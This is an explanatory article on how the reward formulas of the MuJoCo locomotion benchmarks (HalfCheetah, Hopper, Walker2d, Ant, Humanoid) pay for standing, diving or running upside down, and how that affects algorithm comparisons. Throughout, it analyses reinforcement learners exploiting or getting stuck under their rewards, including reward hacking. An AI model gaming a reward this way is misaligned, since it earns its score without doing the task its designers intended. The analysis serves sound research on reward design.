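# Degenerate solutions in the MuJoCo locomotion benchmarks: what the rewards pay for and how that affects algorithm comparisons

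## The locomotion tasks and how they are scored

HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid are simulated robots that reinforcement learning researchers use to compare algorithms. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. At each step the program receives measurements (the observation), chooses an action and receives a number (the reward). Over many attempts, it adjusts its choices to increase the total reward. For these robots, the action is a set of motor commands, and the intended task is to move forward as fast as possible, in four of the five cases without falling over. The rewards are short, handwritten formulas that also allow unintended behaviour, such as the cheetah travelling on its back.

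### The robots, the simulator and the library

HalfCheetah is a flat running figure, roughly a cheetah seen from the side, with one front leg and one back leg and motors at the thighs, shins and feet. Hopper has a torso on a single leg and three motors. Walker2d is a Hopper with a second leg, so it has six motors. All three move in a vertical plane, so they can tip forwards or backwards but not sideways. Ant and Humanoid move in three dimensions. Ant has a torso and four legs with two motors each, stands 75 cm tall and weighs about 900 grams. Humanoid has arms, legs, a jointed waist and 17 motors.

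MuJoCo, short for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact, is the physics engine that computes their movements. It uses the masses, joints, motor torques and contacts with the ground to calculate where every body part will be a few thousandths of a second later. DeepMind acquired it in 2021 and opened its source code in 2022, which made it free for everyone, according to the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo*.

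Most researchers came to the robots through Gym, a software library that *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) presented as a shared collection of test problems. Every problem in Gym has the same interface. One command puts the robot back at the start, and another carries out an action and returns the next observation and the reward. An algorithm written for one robot therefore runs on the others with little change. Gymnasium, which Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) describe in *Gymnasium*, is Gym's maintained successor, and the Farama Foundation publishes its documentation.

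Before 2016, algorithms that control motors had no popular common test, unlike algorithms that play video games. A game-playing program chooses among a few buttons, but a motor command can take any value within a range. Dividing that range into a few settings soon becomes impractical, because even three settings for each of the Humanoid's 17 motors make about 129 million combinations. Problems with such graded commands are called continuous control. In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016) argued that the lack of a shared test made progress on these problems hard to measure. They published 31 tasks in a package called rllab, including versions of all five robots, and Gym adapted a few of its own robot tasks from rllab. By January 2018, Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) were describing Gym's set as the field's de facto benchmark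 in *DeepMind Control Suite*, which presented an alternative to it.

Researchers had good reasons to choose these tasks. The robots have between three and 17 motors, the physics is hard to predict because feet strike and leave the ground, and a simulated robot can fall a million times without damage. But habit probably also played a part, since researchers have to report a new algorithm's scores on the tasks used to test earlier ones. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker and Hussing (2024) complain that researchers seldom justify their choice of benchmark, and they find that different variants of Hopper (the DeepMind suite has its own) do not even seem representative of one another. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the tasks, describes them in *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* as standard in hundreds if not thousands of papers. It also acknowledges that the robot models are unrealistic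 and date from around 2012, and that recent algorithms can solve even the most complex tasks.

### Policies, episodes and returns

An algorithm learns a policy, the rule that turns what the robot senses into motor commands. The rule is usually a neural network, but it can be much simpler. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) used linear policies, which multiply the robot's inputs by a single matrix, and still learned from as little experience as the best methods of the time. A deterministic policy always gives the same command for the same input, while a stochastic policy draws its commands at random. In most of the algorithms that Duan and colleagues compared, the network supplied the centre of a bell curve from which the command was drawn. The randomness makes the robot try movements it would otherwise never make.

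An episode is one attempt. The robot starts each time from almost the same pose, with a little random noise, and continues until it falls or 1,000 steps have passed. A fall is a termination, after which the robot can earn no more reward. Reaching the time limit is a truncation, an arbitrary cut in an attempt that could have continued. Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car race. If the finish line is a termination, a driver loses nothing by crossing it on course for a wall, because the crash will never happen. If it is a truncation, the driver has to steer as though the race continued. Algorithms that estimate future reward must set it to zero after a termination and to an estimate after a truncation, but the old Gym did not separate the two clearly.

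The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode. Papers report it as the score, normally averaged over several episodes. The return reflects the style of movement only to the extent that the reward formula does. For a sense of scale, Gymnasium sets a return threshold of 3,800 for Hopper.

Most algorithms do not maximise the return itself. They multiply each reward by a discount factor, written γ and usually set to 0.99, once for every step that the reward lies in the future:

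r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Duan and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.99 but reported undiscounted returns, so the quantity their algorithms were trained to increase was not quite the one in their results table. With this discount factor, a reward 100 steps away has 37 per cent of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away has less than one per cent. A steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1,000 over a full episode, but its discounted sum at the start is just under 100.

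Chance also affects the initial values of the network, the starting pose and the random commands. The seed is the number that fixes all these choices for one training run. Runs that differ only in the seed can end in quite different behaviour. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) grouped and averaged HalfCheetah runs of one algorithm with identical settings, and showed that the resulting learning curves could appear to come from different distributions. By choosing which runs to average, a researcher could make a rival method look worse, or a new one better, without changing either method. Experiments at the time commonly used five seeds, as did *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) in its tests on Hopper and HalfCheetah. Mania and colleagues, whose method needed little enough computation to run on hundreds of seeds,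 found high variability and doubted that the usual estimates of learning speed were adequate.

### The reward formulas

All five rewards follow one pattern:

reward = forward weight × forward speed + survival bonus − control-cost weight × sum of the squared motor commands

Forward speed is the distance covered during the step divided by the step's duration, and is negative when the robot moves backwards. The survival bonus, also known as the alive bonus or healthy reward, is a constant the robot receives for each step in which it has not fallen. The control cost penalises large motor commands. Suppose HalfCheetah advances 0.1 m in a step of 0.05 s with all six motors at half strength. Its speed is 2 m/s, which adds 2 to the reward. The squared commands sum to 1.5, so a control cost weight of 0.1 subtracts 0.15. The reward for the step is 1.85, and 1,000 such steps give a return of 1,850.

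The table gives the defaults of version 5, the current one, from the Farama Foundation's pages *Half Cheetah*, *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Ant* and *Humanoid*.

| Robot | Forward weight | Survival bonus per step | Control-cost weight | Motor commands | Time step (1,000 steps) | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1 | none | 0.1 | 6, from −1 to 1 | 0.05 s (50 s) | never |
| Hopper | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 3, from −1 to 1 | 0.008 s (8 s) | torso height 0.7 m or less; torso angle 0.2 rad or more either way; any other position or velocity value outside −100 to 100 |
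| Walker2d | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 6, from −1 to 1 | 0.008 s (8 s) | torso height outside 0.8 to 2.0 m; torso angle more than 1 rad either way; a value that is no longer finite |
| Ant | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 8, from −1 to 1 | 0.05 s (50 s) | torso height outside 0.2 to 1.0 m; a value that is no longer finite |
| Humanoid | 1.25 | 5 | 0.1 | 17, from −0.4 to 0.4 | 0.015 s (15 s) | torso height outside 1.0 to 2.0 m |

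HalfCheetah is the only one of the five with no survival bonus and no termination, so every episode lasts the full 1,000 steps whatever the robot does. No term in its reward formula depends on which way up the body is. Hopper has the tightest limit on lean, at 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), while Walker2d may lean by 57 degrees. Ant and Humanoid have a limit on the height of the torso but not on its angle.

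Step lengths matter because they determine how quickly rewards are discounted in simulated time. A discount factor of 0.99 shrinks a reward to about a third over 100 steps, which last five seconds in HalfCheetah and Ant but only 0.8 seconds in Hopper and Walker2d.

The rewards in Ant and Humanoid also include a contact cost, a small penalty on the squared forces between the body and its surroundings. In Ant, the penalty has a weight of 0.0005 and the formula clips each of the 78 force components to between −1 and 1, so the penalty cannot exceed about 0.04 per step.

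Scores from different versions are generally not comparable. Before version 5, the four robots that can fall received the survival bonus even on the step in which they fell, and Walker2d's right foot had less than half the friction of its left. In version 4, the contact cost was off by default for Ant and, because of a bug, always zero for Humanoid. Gym release 0.21 also changed the Humanoid's body slightly, so scores from before and after that release are for different bodies even under the same version number. HalfCheetah, however, behaves identically in versions 4 and 5. For Hopper, the weights and limits in the Gym documentation's *Hopper*, which covers version 4, match those in the table.

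The rllab tasks of Duan and colleagues differ more from today's versions. Their walker had no survival bonus, while their ant received 0.05 per step and their humanoids 0.2. The ant's control-cost weight was a hundredth of today's, and episodes lasted 500 steps. Some later work, including *Learning to Locomote* (2020), used versions of the robots for another simulator, PyBullet, with a default survival bonus of 1.

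### Two ways to end up with the wrong behaviour

A degenerate solution is behaviour that earns reward without doing what the task was meant to test, such as a humanoid standing still to collect its bonus or a hopper throwing itself forward and falling. The term applies whatever the cause of the behaviour. There are two possible causes, and discussions of these benchmarks often conflate them.

A degenerate solution can result from a misspecified reward, under which unwanted behaviour scores at least as high as the wanted behaviour. It can also be a local optimum, where every small change to the behaviour lowers the score although some quite different behaviour would score higher. In that case the reward may rank every behaviour correctly, and the learner has failed to find the best one.

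Suppose a firm pays its couriers for each parcel they mark as delivered. The reward is misspecified, because a courier who dumps the parcels in a hedge and marks them all as delivered earns as much as an honest colleague and finishes earlier. Suppose a second firm pays only for parcels whose arrival the customer confirms. One of its couriers delivers 60 parcels a day and keeps to her route because swapping any two streets slows her down. A completely different route, starting from the other end of town, would let her deliver 90. Her pay scheme is sound, but she is at a local optimum. A cleverer courier would discover the better route at the second firm, but would also discover at the first firm that parcels can be dumped.

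An algorithm that searches better can help a learner escape a local optimum, but under a misspecified reward it leads more reliably to unwanted behaviour, and only changing the reward will help. The benchmarks' designers knew of both problems. Duan and colleagues warned that early in training, when a robot cannot yet go far without falling, staying at the origin and diving slowly forward look like local optima. Tassa and colleagues found it surprisingly easy to write a task that a learner can solve by an unexpected strategy, or "cheat". They ran a variety of learning algorithms on each of their own tasks and revised the design until they judged the physics stable and non-exploitable.

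Telling the two causes apart in a particular case requires comparing the total rewards for the unwanted and the wanted behaviour under the same reward function. The result can depend on whether the rewards are discounted. A video of the robot is not enough, because a hopper's dive looks the same whether it scores above hopping or far below it.

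## What the formulas pay for standing, falling and running

The rewards are simple enough to add up by hand, and the totals show which behaviour scores highest under each formula. The weights are the Farama Foundation's version 5 defaults, listed above. The speeds and durations are illustrative round numbers, not measurements.

### What a metre and a second are worth

The forward speeds added up over an episode equal the net distance divided by the duration of one step. In Hopper and Walker2d, a metre therefore earns 1/0.008 = 125 points at any speed. In HalfCheetah and Ant a metre earns 20 points, and in Humanoid, with its forward weight of 1.25, about 83. Rocking back and forth earns nothing, because each metre backwards cancels a metre forwards.

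The survival bonus accumulates with time instead. A Hopper that stands for one second collects 125 bonuses of 1, as much as its forward reward for advancing one metre. One second of standing also equals one metre of progress in Walker2d and Ant. A Humanoid receives a bonus of 5 per step, so standing for one second yields about 333 points, the same as its forward reward for running at 4 m/s for that second.

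Hopper's forward reward depends on how far its torso travels, and the torso can move forward without a hop. The torso starts 1.25 m above the ground, and the episode ends when it sinks to 0.7 m. If a stiff rod 1.25 m long tipped over a fixed foot, its top would move 1.04 m forward before sinking to 0.7 m, which would earn about 130 points. This calculation shows why a fall earns reward, although the real Hopper cannot tip like a rod. Its torso may lean only 0.2 radians, so it has to bend at the joints to keep the torso upright as it goes down.

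The formula also has no term for hopping. MO-Gymnasium includes a version of the task, *MO-Hopper*, that splits the reward into components for forward movement, jumping height and control cost. To recover the standard Hopper, a user has to set the weight on jumping height to zero.

### When a constant bonus changes the ranking

If all episodes last 1,000 steps, adding a constant c to the reward at every step raises every policy's return by 1,000c and leaves the differences between policies unchanged. In HalfCheetah, a bonus of 1 would raise one policy's return from 2,000 to 3,000 and another's from 5,000 to 6,000. If a fall ends the episode, however, a policy gains c only for the steps it survives. With c = 1, a robot that falls after 100 steps gains about 100 and one that stays up gains 1,000, a difference of about 900 regardless of how far either has travelled.

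Adding rewards to guide a learner, known as reward shaping, had caused trouble before these benchmarks existed. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the example of a cyclist who loses 1 point per move and receives 100 at the goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal and nothing for moves away from it. One move forward and one back now earn a net 1 point, so the cyclist does better by circling forever than by arriving. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which this happened, with the learner riding its bicycle in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

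The slides present a theorem from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, which identifies the kind of added reward that avoids this. The designer assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward for a move from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the cyclist, a move towards the goal earns 3 extra points and a move away loses 3, so going round in circles loses points again. In the proof, each potential is added to the total when the learner arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so the two cancel. The value of every action available in situation s shifts by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. Klassen notes that the same identity holds for every policy, so policies that were nearly optimal remain nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without this form can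 make a worse policy score best in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task.

The cancellation can fail where an episode ends, a complication that Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked out. Over an episode of N steps, the shaping rewards change the discounted total by

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The learner can't change the starting potential Φ(s₀), but it can influence the final potential Φ(s_N), which depends on where the episode ends. In Grześ's example, one exit gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while a second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the first exit yields 100 + 10γ and the second yields 1,000γ, so the second is better for any discount factor above about 0.1. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends.

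A survival bonus can be analysed as potential-based reward shaping. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out that adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to giving every state the same potential, c/(γ − 1). For c = 1 and γ = 0.99, this potential is −100. They add that the constant can change the best policy in tasks with terminations, because the potential must be zero in terminal states. When the robot falls, the shaping formula would then give γ × 0 − (−100) = 100. The survival bonus would therefore leave the ranking of policies unchanged only if it came with a reward of 100 points for falling.

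The benchmarks make no such payment, so their bonus works like a fine for falling. If the robot falls in step N and receives no bonus for that step, the discounted sum of its bonuses is

c + γc + … + γᴺ⁻²c = c/(1 − γ) − γᴺ⁻¹ × c/(1 − γ)

The term c/(1 − γ) is the same for every policy, so the bonus distinguishes between policies only through a deduction of c/(1 − γ) in the step of the fall. With γ = 0.99, this penalty is 100 points in Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, and 500 in Humanoid. In versions before 5, the robot still receives the bonus for the falling step, which lowers the penalties to 99 and 495. The designers presumably wanted the robots to stay upright, so penalizing falls is not a mistake in itself. The size of the penalty relative to the forward reward determines how much risk a learner should take.

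Even a constant that doesn't change the ranking can affect how fast a program learns. Many algorithms keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the discounted reward that will follow each action. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding potential-based shaping leads to the same updates as adding the potential to the learner's initial Q-values. If all estimates start at zero and all rewards are positive, the first action tried looks better than the untried ones and the learner tends to repeat it, whereas negative rewards make the untried actions look better. Müller and Kudenko showed how sensitive learning can be to the initial estimates on a 25-by-25 grid, using the best potential function theory can supply. A learner whose estimates started at zero converged quickly, while learners that started at −1 or 1 had not converged after 100,000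 steps. This result is only suggestive for the locomotion tasks, which use neural networks instead of a table of estimates, but it does mean that a bonus in HalfCheetah could change the learning curves without changing which gait is best.

According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics have used simpler added rewards that lack this guarantee and so can change the best policy.

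### Standing, diving and hopping

The totals below compare three Hoppers. The first stands still for all 1,000 steps. The second throws itself forward at an average of 1.5 m/s and falls after 100 steps, having covered 1.2 m in 0.8 seconds. The third hops at 2 m/s for the whole episode. The totals leave out the control cost because it is at most 3 points over 1,000 steps.

| Behaviour | Return, bonus of 1 | Return, no bonus | Discounted total, bonus of 1 | Discounted total, no bonus |
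|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Dive, 100 steps at 1.5 m/s | 250 | 150 | 158 | 95 |
| Hopping, 1,000 steps at 2 m/s | 3,000 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 |

(The dive's return is 249 in version 5, which pays no bonus for the step of the fall.)

Without the bonus, the dive or any other lurch forward gets a higher return than standing, because standing earns no reward and a fall loses only the progress the robot might have made later. With the bonus, standing has a return of 1,000, compared with 250 for the dive.

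The learner's objective is the discounted total, which is higher for diving than for standing even with the bonus. A diver that falls at step 100 loses 900 later bonuses, but with a discount factor of 0.99 those would have added only 37 points to the total, while its forward movement adds 95. A learner that moves from standing to diving therefore raises its discounted total from 100 to 158, while the score that a paper would report drops by three quarters. Someone who saw only the reported score might conclude that training had broken down.

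Whether diving beats standing depends more on the discount factor than on how long the dive lasts. At 1.5 m/s, the dive overtakes standing in the discounted total once it lasts 52 steps, or 0.42 seconds. To overtake standing in the undiscounted return, it would have to last about 400 steps, or 3.2 seconds, which is probably too long to count as a dive. With a discount factor above about 0.995, standing beats the 100-step dive in the discounted total as well.

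Hopping ranks first in every column, with or without the bonus and with or without discounting. With these numbers, then, the Hopper reward is not misspecified, and a learner that settles on diving has stopped at a local optimum. A 100-step dive would have to average about 3.7 m/s to match the discounted total of steady hopping at 2 m/s, and about 29 m/s to match its undiscounted return.

But a policy early in training cannot yet hop at 2 m/s. It has to learn through slow, clumsy hopping, which must compete with the dive. A Hopper that never falls must travel at 0.58 m/s or more to earn a higher discounted return than the dive, compared with 0.95 m/s without the survival bonus. The bonus therefore makes it easier to move from diving to hopping, because slower hopping is enough to beat the dive. It also rewards standing still, which would otherwise earn nothing.

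### How reliable a gait has to be

Standing still never earns the most if the robot can move forward safely, because a moving robot collects the same bonus and the forward reward as well. The difficulty is that moving robots fall, especially while they are learning. Suppose a robot can stand without ever falling. Moving earns it an extra v per step, which is its forward reward minus any extra control cost, but each moving step carries a probability p of a fall. In version 5 the bonus c arrives only if the robot is still up at the end of the step. The discounted value M of moving for as long as possible then satisfies

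M = v + (1 − p)(c + γM)

Solving for M gives

M = (v + (1 − p)c) / (1 − γ(1 − p))

Standing is worth c/(1 − γ). Setting M above that and simplifying leaves a short condition:

p < (1 − γ)v / c

The penalty for falling gives the same result more directly. Each moving step gives a reward of v and has probability p of incurring a penalty of c/(1 − γ), so moving is worthwhile as long as p × c/(1 − γ) is less than v.

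For a Hopper moving at 1 m/s, v and c are both 1, so with a discount factor of 0.99 it must fall less than once in 100 steps on average. For a Humanoid at the same speed, v is 1.25 and c is 5, so the limit is one fall in 400 steps. In versions that also give the bonus in the falling step, the condition is p < (1 − γ)v/(γc), and the limits are one fall in 99 steps for the Hopper and one in 396 for the Humanoid.

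Hopper's limit of 100 steps is 0.8 seconds of simulated time, barely long enough for a hop or two, while Humanoid's limit of 400 steps is six seconds. The limit is inversely proportional to speed, so a Humanoid running at 4 m/s could fall once every 100 steps, or 1.5 seconds, and still score as well as a motionless one on the learner's objective.

A gait has to fall much less often to beat standing on the reported return than on discounted value. Over an episode of 1,000 steps without discounting, the Hopper at 1 m/s has to fall less than once in about 630 steps for its average return to exceed the 1,000 points for standing. The Humanoid at 1 m/s has to fall less than once in about 2,150 steps to exceed its 5,000 points for standing. At these fall rates, the Hopper completes about 20 per cent of its episodes without falling and the Humanoid about 63 per cent. A gait can therefore beat standing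 on discounted value but not on the reported return. For example, a Hopper that moves at 1 m/s and falls every 300 steps on average has a discounted value of 150, compared with 100 for standing, but an average return of only about 580. As with the dive, discounting leads a learner to take more risk than the published score justifies.

The derivation assumes that a standing robot never falls, but the robot has to learn to stand too. An untrained two-legged robot falls whether it tries to walk or stand. If both attempts are equally risky, moving yields more reward at any value of p, because the penalties are the same and only the moving robot receives the forward reward. Standing becomes attractive in the middle of training, when the robot has learned to balance but cannot yet walk reliably. A learner that takes a few unsteady steps at this stage will usually get a lower total reward, and returning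 to standing is then the correct response to the rewards it has received. Under the default rewards, standing still is better than walking unreliably, though it is not the best policy.

A larger bonus lengthens this stage. The Humanoid's bonus of 5 makes the requirement on a gait at 1 m/s four times as strict as a bonus of 1.25 would. It also gives a Humanoid that stands without taking a step a return of about 5,000, which matters when comparing published Humanoid scores with a fixed threshold.

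### What the motor commands cost

Early in training, a robot's commands are close to random. If each command is equally likely to take any value between −a and a, its square averages a²/3. Multiplying this by the number of motors and the control-cost weight gives the average control cost per step. The maximum is three times as large, reached when every command is either −a or a.

| Robot | Average cost of random commands | Maximum cost | Survival bonus | Speed whose forward reward covers the maximum cost |
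|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.2 | 0.6 | none | 0.6 m/s |
| Hopper | 0.001 | 0.003 | 1 | 0.003 m/s |
| Walker2d | 0.002 | 0.006 | 1 | 0.006 m/s |
| Ant | 1.33 | 4 | 1 | 4 m/s |
| Humanoid | 0.09 | 0.27 | 5 | 0.22 m/s |

In Hopper and Walker2d, the control cost is negligible. Running all of Hopper's motors at full strength for an entire episode subtracts 3 points, about as much as moving forward two and a half centimetres adds. The penalty is too small to make standing preferable to moving.

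HalfCheetah is different, although its control cost for random actions, about 0.2 per step, also looks small. A cheetah that thrashes at random makes little headway because its forward and backward pushes largely cancel. It loses about 200 points to the control cost over an episode, while one that lies still loses nothing. The thrashing cheetah would need to move forward at an average of 0.2 m/s to break even, so the easiest early improvement is to use the motors less. A cheetah running at 10 m/s loses at most 0.6 per step from a forward reward of 10, or 6%. The penalty is capped because the commands are, while the forward reward keeps rising with speed. The control cost can therefore dominate the score of a robot that has not yet learned to coordinate its legs but barely affect that of a good runner.

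Whether lying still is a local optimum in HalfCheetah depends on whether small movements produce forward speed. The control penalty grows with the square of the command, so halving a command quarters the penalty. If gentle movements produced even a little forward speed in proportion to their strength, a gentle enough movement would always earn more than it lost to the penalty, and a learner could improve step by step from rest. But if the feet stay put until the legs push hard, gentle movements are penalized and gain nothing, so the learner has to try a forceful and reasonably coordinated push before it sees any gain. Friction at the feet makes this second case plausible, but the formula alone isn't enough to confirm it.

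Ant has the heaviest penalty. Random commands incur an average penalty of 1.33 per step against a bonus of 1, so an ant thrashing on the spot loses an average of 0.33 points per step. Müller and Kudenko note that when every step earns the same reward, the aim is to survive as long as possible if the reward is positive and to finish as soon as possible if it is negative. A thrashing ant's reward is negative on average, so it does better if the episode ends early. With discounting, thrashing for 1,000 steps gives a return of about −33, while ending the episode on the first step gives −1.33 on average.

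The ant can score far higher by using weaker motor commands. With all eight motors at half strength, the control cost equals the survival bonus, and with weaker commands the ant gains by surviving. A motionless ant scores 1,000 points over an episode. The contact cost is too small to affect this comparison.

Unlike with the cheetah, the control penalty still matters when the ant moves fast. With its motors at half strength, the ant has to travel faster than 1 m/s to earn more than it would by standing. At full strength it has to exceed 4 m/s. The extra penalty also means that the gait has to be more reliable. An ant moving at 2 m/s at half strength earns 1 point per step more than it would by standing, so it may fall no more than once in 100 steps. At 1 m/s with the same effort, even an ant that never fell would only match standing still.

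The Farama Foundation, which maintains the tasks, recommends that people building new robots set the control-cost weight to zero for the first prototypes and increase it as needed, which fits this arithmetic. Its example of loading a replacement robot into the Ant task uses a weight of 0.001, one five-hundredth of Ant's default.

### Running on the wrong side

HalfCheetah's reward ignores posture, so two cheetahs with the same speed and motor effort receive the same reward even if one is upside down. MO-Gymnasium splits the reward into two components, forward movement and control cost, and recovers the original by weighting them 1 and 0.1. The forward component uses only the horizontal position of the front tip of the body. The policy's 17 inputs include the body's angle, so it could learn to stay on its feet, but it gets no reward for doing so.

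Whether an upside-down cheetah is exploiting a misspecified reward or is stuck at a local optimum depends on how fast a cheetah can travel in each position. Suppose one runs on its feet at 4 m/s with a control cost of 0.3, for a return of 3,700. If another slides on its back at 4.5 m/s with the same control cost, its return is 4,200, and it is exploiting the reward. If it manages only 3 m/s, its return is 2,700, and it is stuck at a local optimum. Deciding between these explanations requires speeds measured in training runs.

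In the slower case, the cheetah stays on its back because it has not learned to run on its feet, not because turning over loses too much reward. If the turn takes one second, or 20 steps, and the robot earns nothing during it, the robot loses 54 points and recovers them within another 54 steps of running at the higher speed. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, the turn is worthwhile if it takes no more than 31 steps, about 1.6 seconds. But this calculation assumes that the cheetah can already run at 4 m/s on its feet. A cheetah trained only on its back stumbles after turning over, earns less than the 2.7 points per step it gets on its back, and has to learn a second gait almost from the beginning.

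## Recorded cases: cheetahs on their backs and diving hoppers

We can calculate that a dive or an upside-down gait would earn reward, but we need records of trained robots to know whether learners ever arrive at one. These records vary in quality. Some researchers watched their policies and compared the scores, one published a video of a single run, and others mention the behaviour only as a hazard of the task.

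### Robots that stand still or fall forward

In 2016, Duan and colleagues named two local optima, staying at the origin and diving forward slowly, and attributed them to the penalties for strong motor commands and for falling. These penalties explain staying at the origin well, but they explain diving less well, since a penalty for falling should discourage it. Diving is attractive because the robot collects forward reward on the way down.

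Duan and colleagues' HalfCheetah scores probably include a robot that hardly moves. Random commands gave an average return of −90.8, and a motionless cheetah would score 0. Two of the eight algorithms, reward-weighted regression and relative entropy policy search, averaged 37.6 and 34.5 over all of training, which is less than 0.1 points per step in a 500-step episode. Duan and colleagues also observed that reward-weighted regression improved quickly at first and then slowed down markedly. A learner that first weakens its motor commands and then finds no better movement would produce such a curve. They did not describe the movements behind these scores, so this is an inference.

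For the two-legged Walker, Duan and colleagues did visualise the final policies trained with REINFORCE, an early method that makes a command more likely if the return that follows it is better than expected. The walkers tended to jump forward and fall over instead of walking steadily. REINFORCE averaged 507 points over training, compared with 1,383 for truncated natural policy gradient (TNPG) and 1,194 for trust region policy optimization (TRPO). Both TNPG and TRPO limit how far a single update can change the policy. REINFORCE has no such limit, and Duan and colleagues found that some of its updates changed the policy a great deal even with a small learning rate. They suggested that this may explain why it settled on a local optimum so quickly.

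The Walker case is the best-documented local optimum of the group. All three algorithms trained on the same reward with the same discount factor, and two of them averaged more than twice as much reward as REINFORCE. Some other behaviour evidently earns more than the jump, and REINFORCE failed to find it. The published figures are averages over five seeds and all stages of training, so they do not isolate the reward earned by the jump itself.

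The evidence for diving hoppers is weaker. Duan and colleagues warned in their description of the Hopper task that a robot that explores too little may get stuck diving forward, but they reported no dives. A year later, *A K-fold Method for Baseline Estimation in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Kota, Mishra and colleagues, 2017) described the aim of the task as hopping stably without falling and avoiding "local minimum gaits like diving forward". (A local minimum is a local optimum when the goal is to minimize a quantity instead of maximizing a score.) Two of the paper's five authors, Xi Chen and Pieter Abbeel, had also worked on the rllab benchmark, so the remark probably repeats the earlier warning and isn't an independent observation.

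The scores Kota and colleagues published show that many hoppers fell. TRPO without their modification averaged 347 points with a data size of 5,000. In the rllab version, a hopper that stood still for all 500 steps would have scored about 500. Unless the robots travelled backwards, their episodes lasted at most about 350 steps on average. Dives would produce such scores, but so would clumsy hops and failed attempts to stand.

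### The cheetah that moved on its back

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018), a critical essay by a Google Brain researcher, includes a video of a HalfCheetah that learned to move forward while lying on its back. The learning algorithm was Normalized Advantage Function (NAF), which estimates Q-values in a form that makes the best motor command easy to calculate.

Irpan offers an account of how the robot got there, which he labels his "best guess":

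1. While trying out random commands, the policy found that falling forward was better than standing still.
2. It did this often enough that it began to fall forward consistently.
3. From the fallen position, it found that a single burst of strong force produced a backflip, which earned a little more.
4. It tried the backflip often enough for that to become consistent too.
5. With every attempt now ending on its back, it probably found it easier to learn to move forward from there than to right itself and run.

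This account is inferred from the end result. Irpan shows no snapshots of the policy from earlier in training, which could confirm whether the fall and the backflip were separate steps.

The reward formula is at least compatible with this sequence. Suppose the fall carries the front of the body 0.3 m forward, which earns 6 points at 20 points per metre. Suppose the backflip gains another 0.3 m but loses 3 points for five steps at full motor strength, bringing the total to 9. If the robot then pushes itself along at 0.5 m/s with its motors at half strength, it earns 0.35 points per step, or about 340 points over the remaining 980 steps. The distances and speeds are invented, but they show how each stage can improve on the one before, and how small the early gains are. Good runners score thousands of points in this task, but a difference of a few points could decide which position the robot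 learns to move in.

A fall does not end a HalfCheetah episode, so the robot can keep collecting reward in whatever position it lands. Falling reduces its reward only by slowing it down. Duan and colleagues attributed standing and diving to a penalty for falling, which therefore cannot explain the inverted gait.

The run calls for some caution. Irpan says he wrote his own implementation of NAF when he joined Google Brain. He expected to reproduce the published results in two or three weeks, but it took six because of several software bugs. He does not say whether the video comes from before or after he fixed them. He also does not give the robot's return, the length of training or the number of other runs.

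### Two diagnoses

Irpan uses the cheetah as an example of a local optimum that is hard to escape even with a good reward. He writes that "Reward hacking is the exception" and considers poor local optima much more common. He attributes them to a bad balance between exploring new behavior and exploiting what has already worked. Because a learner's data come from its current policy, a cheetah that flips onto its back in every episode gathers plenty of experience of lying there and almost none of running.

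His companion example is Reacher, a simulated arm with two segments that has to move its tip to a target. In one failed run, the initial network produced commands close to the maximum in one direction or the other. The arm spun at high speed and never learned to stop, because slowing down would have taken several exploratory steps in a row. Reacher's reward penalizes distance from the target and, slightly, control effort, so a constant spin clearly scores worse than reaching and can safely be called a local optimum. That diagnosis is less obvious for the cheetah, whose reward is forward speed in any posture.

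The opposing diagnosis is that the reward is at fault because it has no term for posture. Irpan supplies much of the case for it. Earlier in the essay he says that a reward function must capture exactly what its designer wants, and he describes the goal of HalfCheetah as a running gait, although the reward is velocity. A cheetah that slides along on its back earns that reward in a way the designer did not intend.

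Whether running upside down is a fault depends partly on the goal. Duan and colleagues state the goal of all their locomotion tasks as moving forward as quickly as possible, and by that standard an upside-down cheetah fails only if it is slow. For someone who wants the cheetah to run like an animal, the posture is wrong at any speed, and the reward is incomplete.

Measuring returns, however, could help resolve the dispute about the video. Irpan defines reward hacking as a clever solution that earns more than the one the designer intended. Applying this definition requires comparing the returns of the inverted and intended gaits, but he gives no return for the inverted gait. His judgement that it is a local optimum is plausible, but he does not establish it.

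The missing posture term may matter even if upright running scores higher. With a large enough penalty for being upside down, training would not have reinforced the backflip. A reward can thus rank the finished gaits correctly and still lead a learner into a position from which it makes little further progress. In that case, changing either the reward or the exploration method could help.

### Comparing the returns

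A fair comparison of the inverted gait and the upright run requires the same version of HalfCheetah, the same control-cost weight and no exploration noise. Discounting complicates the comparison much less than it does for Hopper, because both cheetahs last the full 1,000 steps and earn a fairly steady reward. The faster one therefore normally has the higher total with or without discounting.

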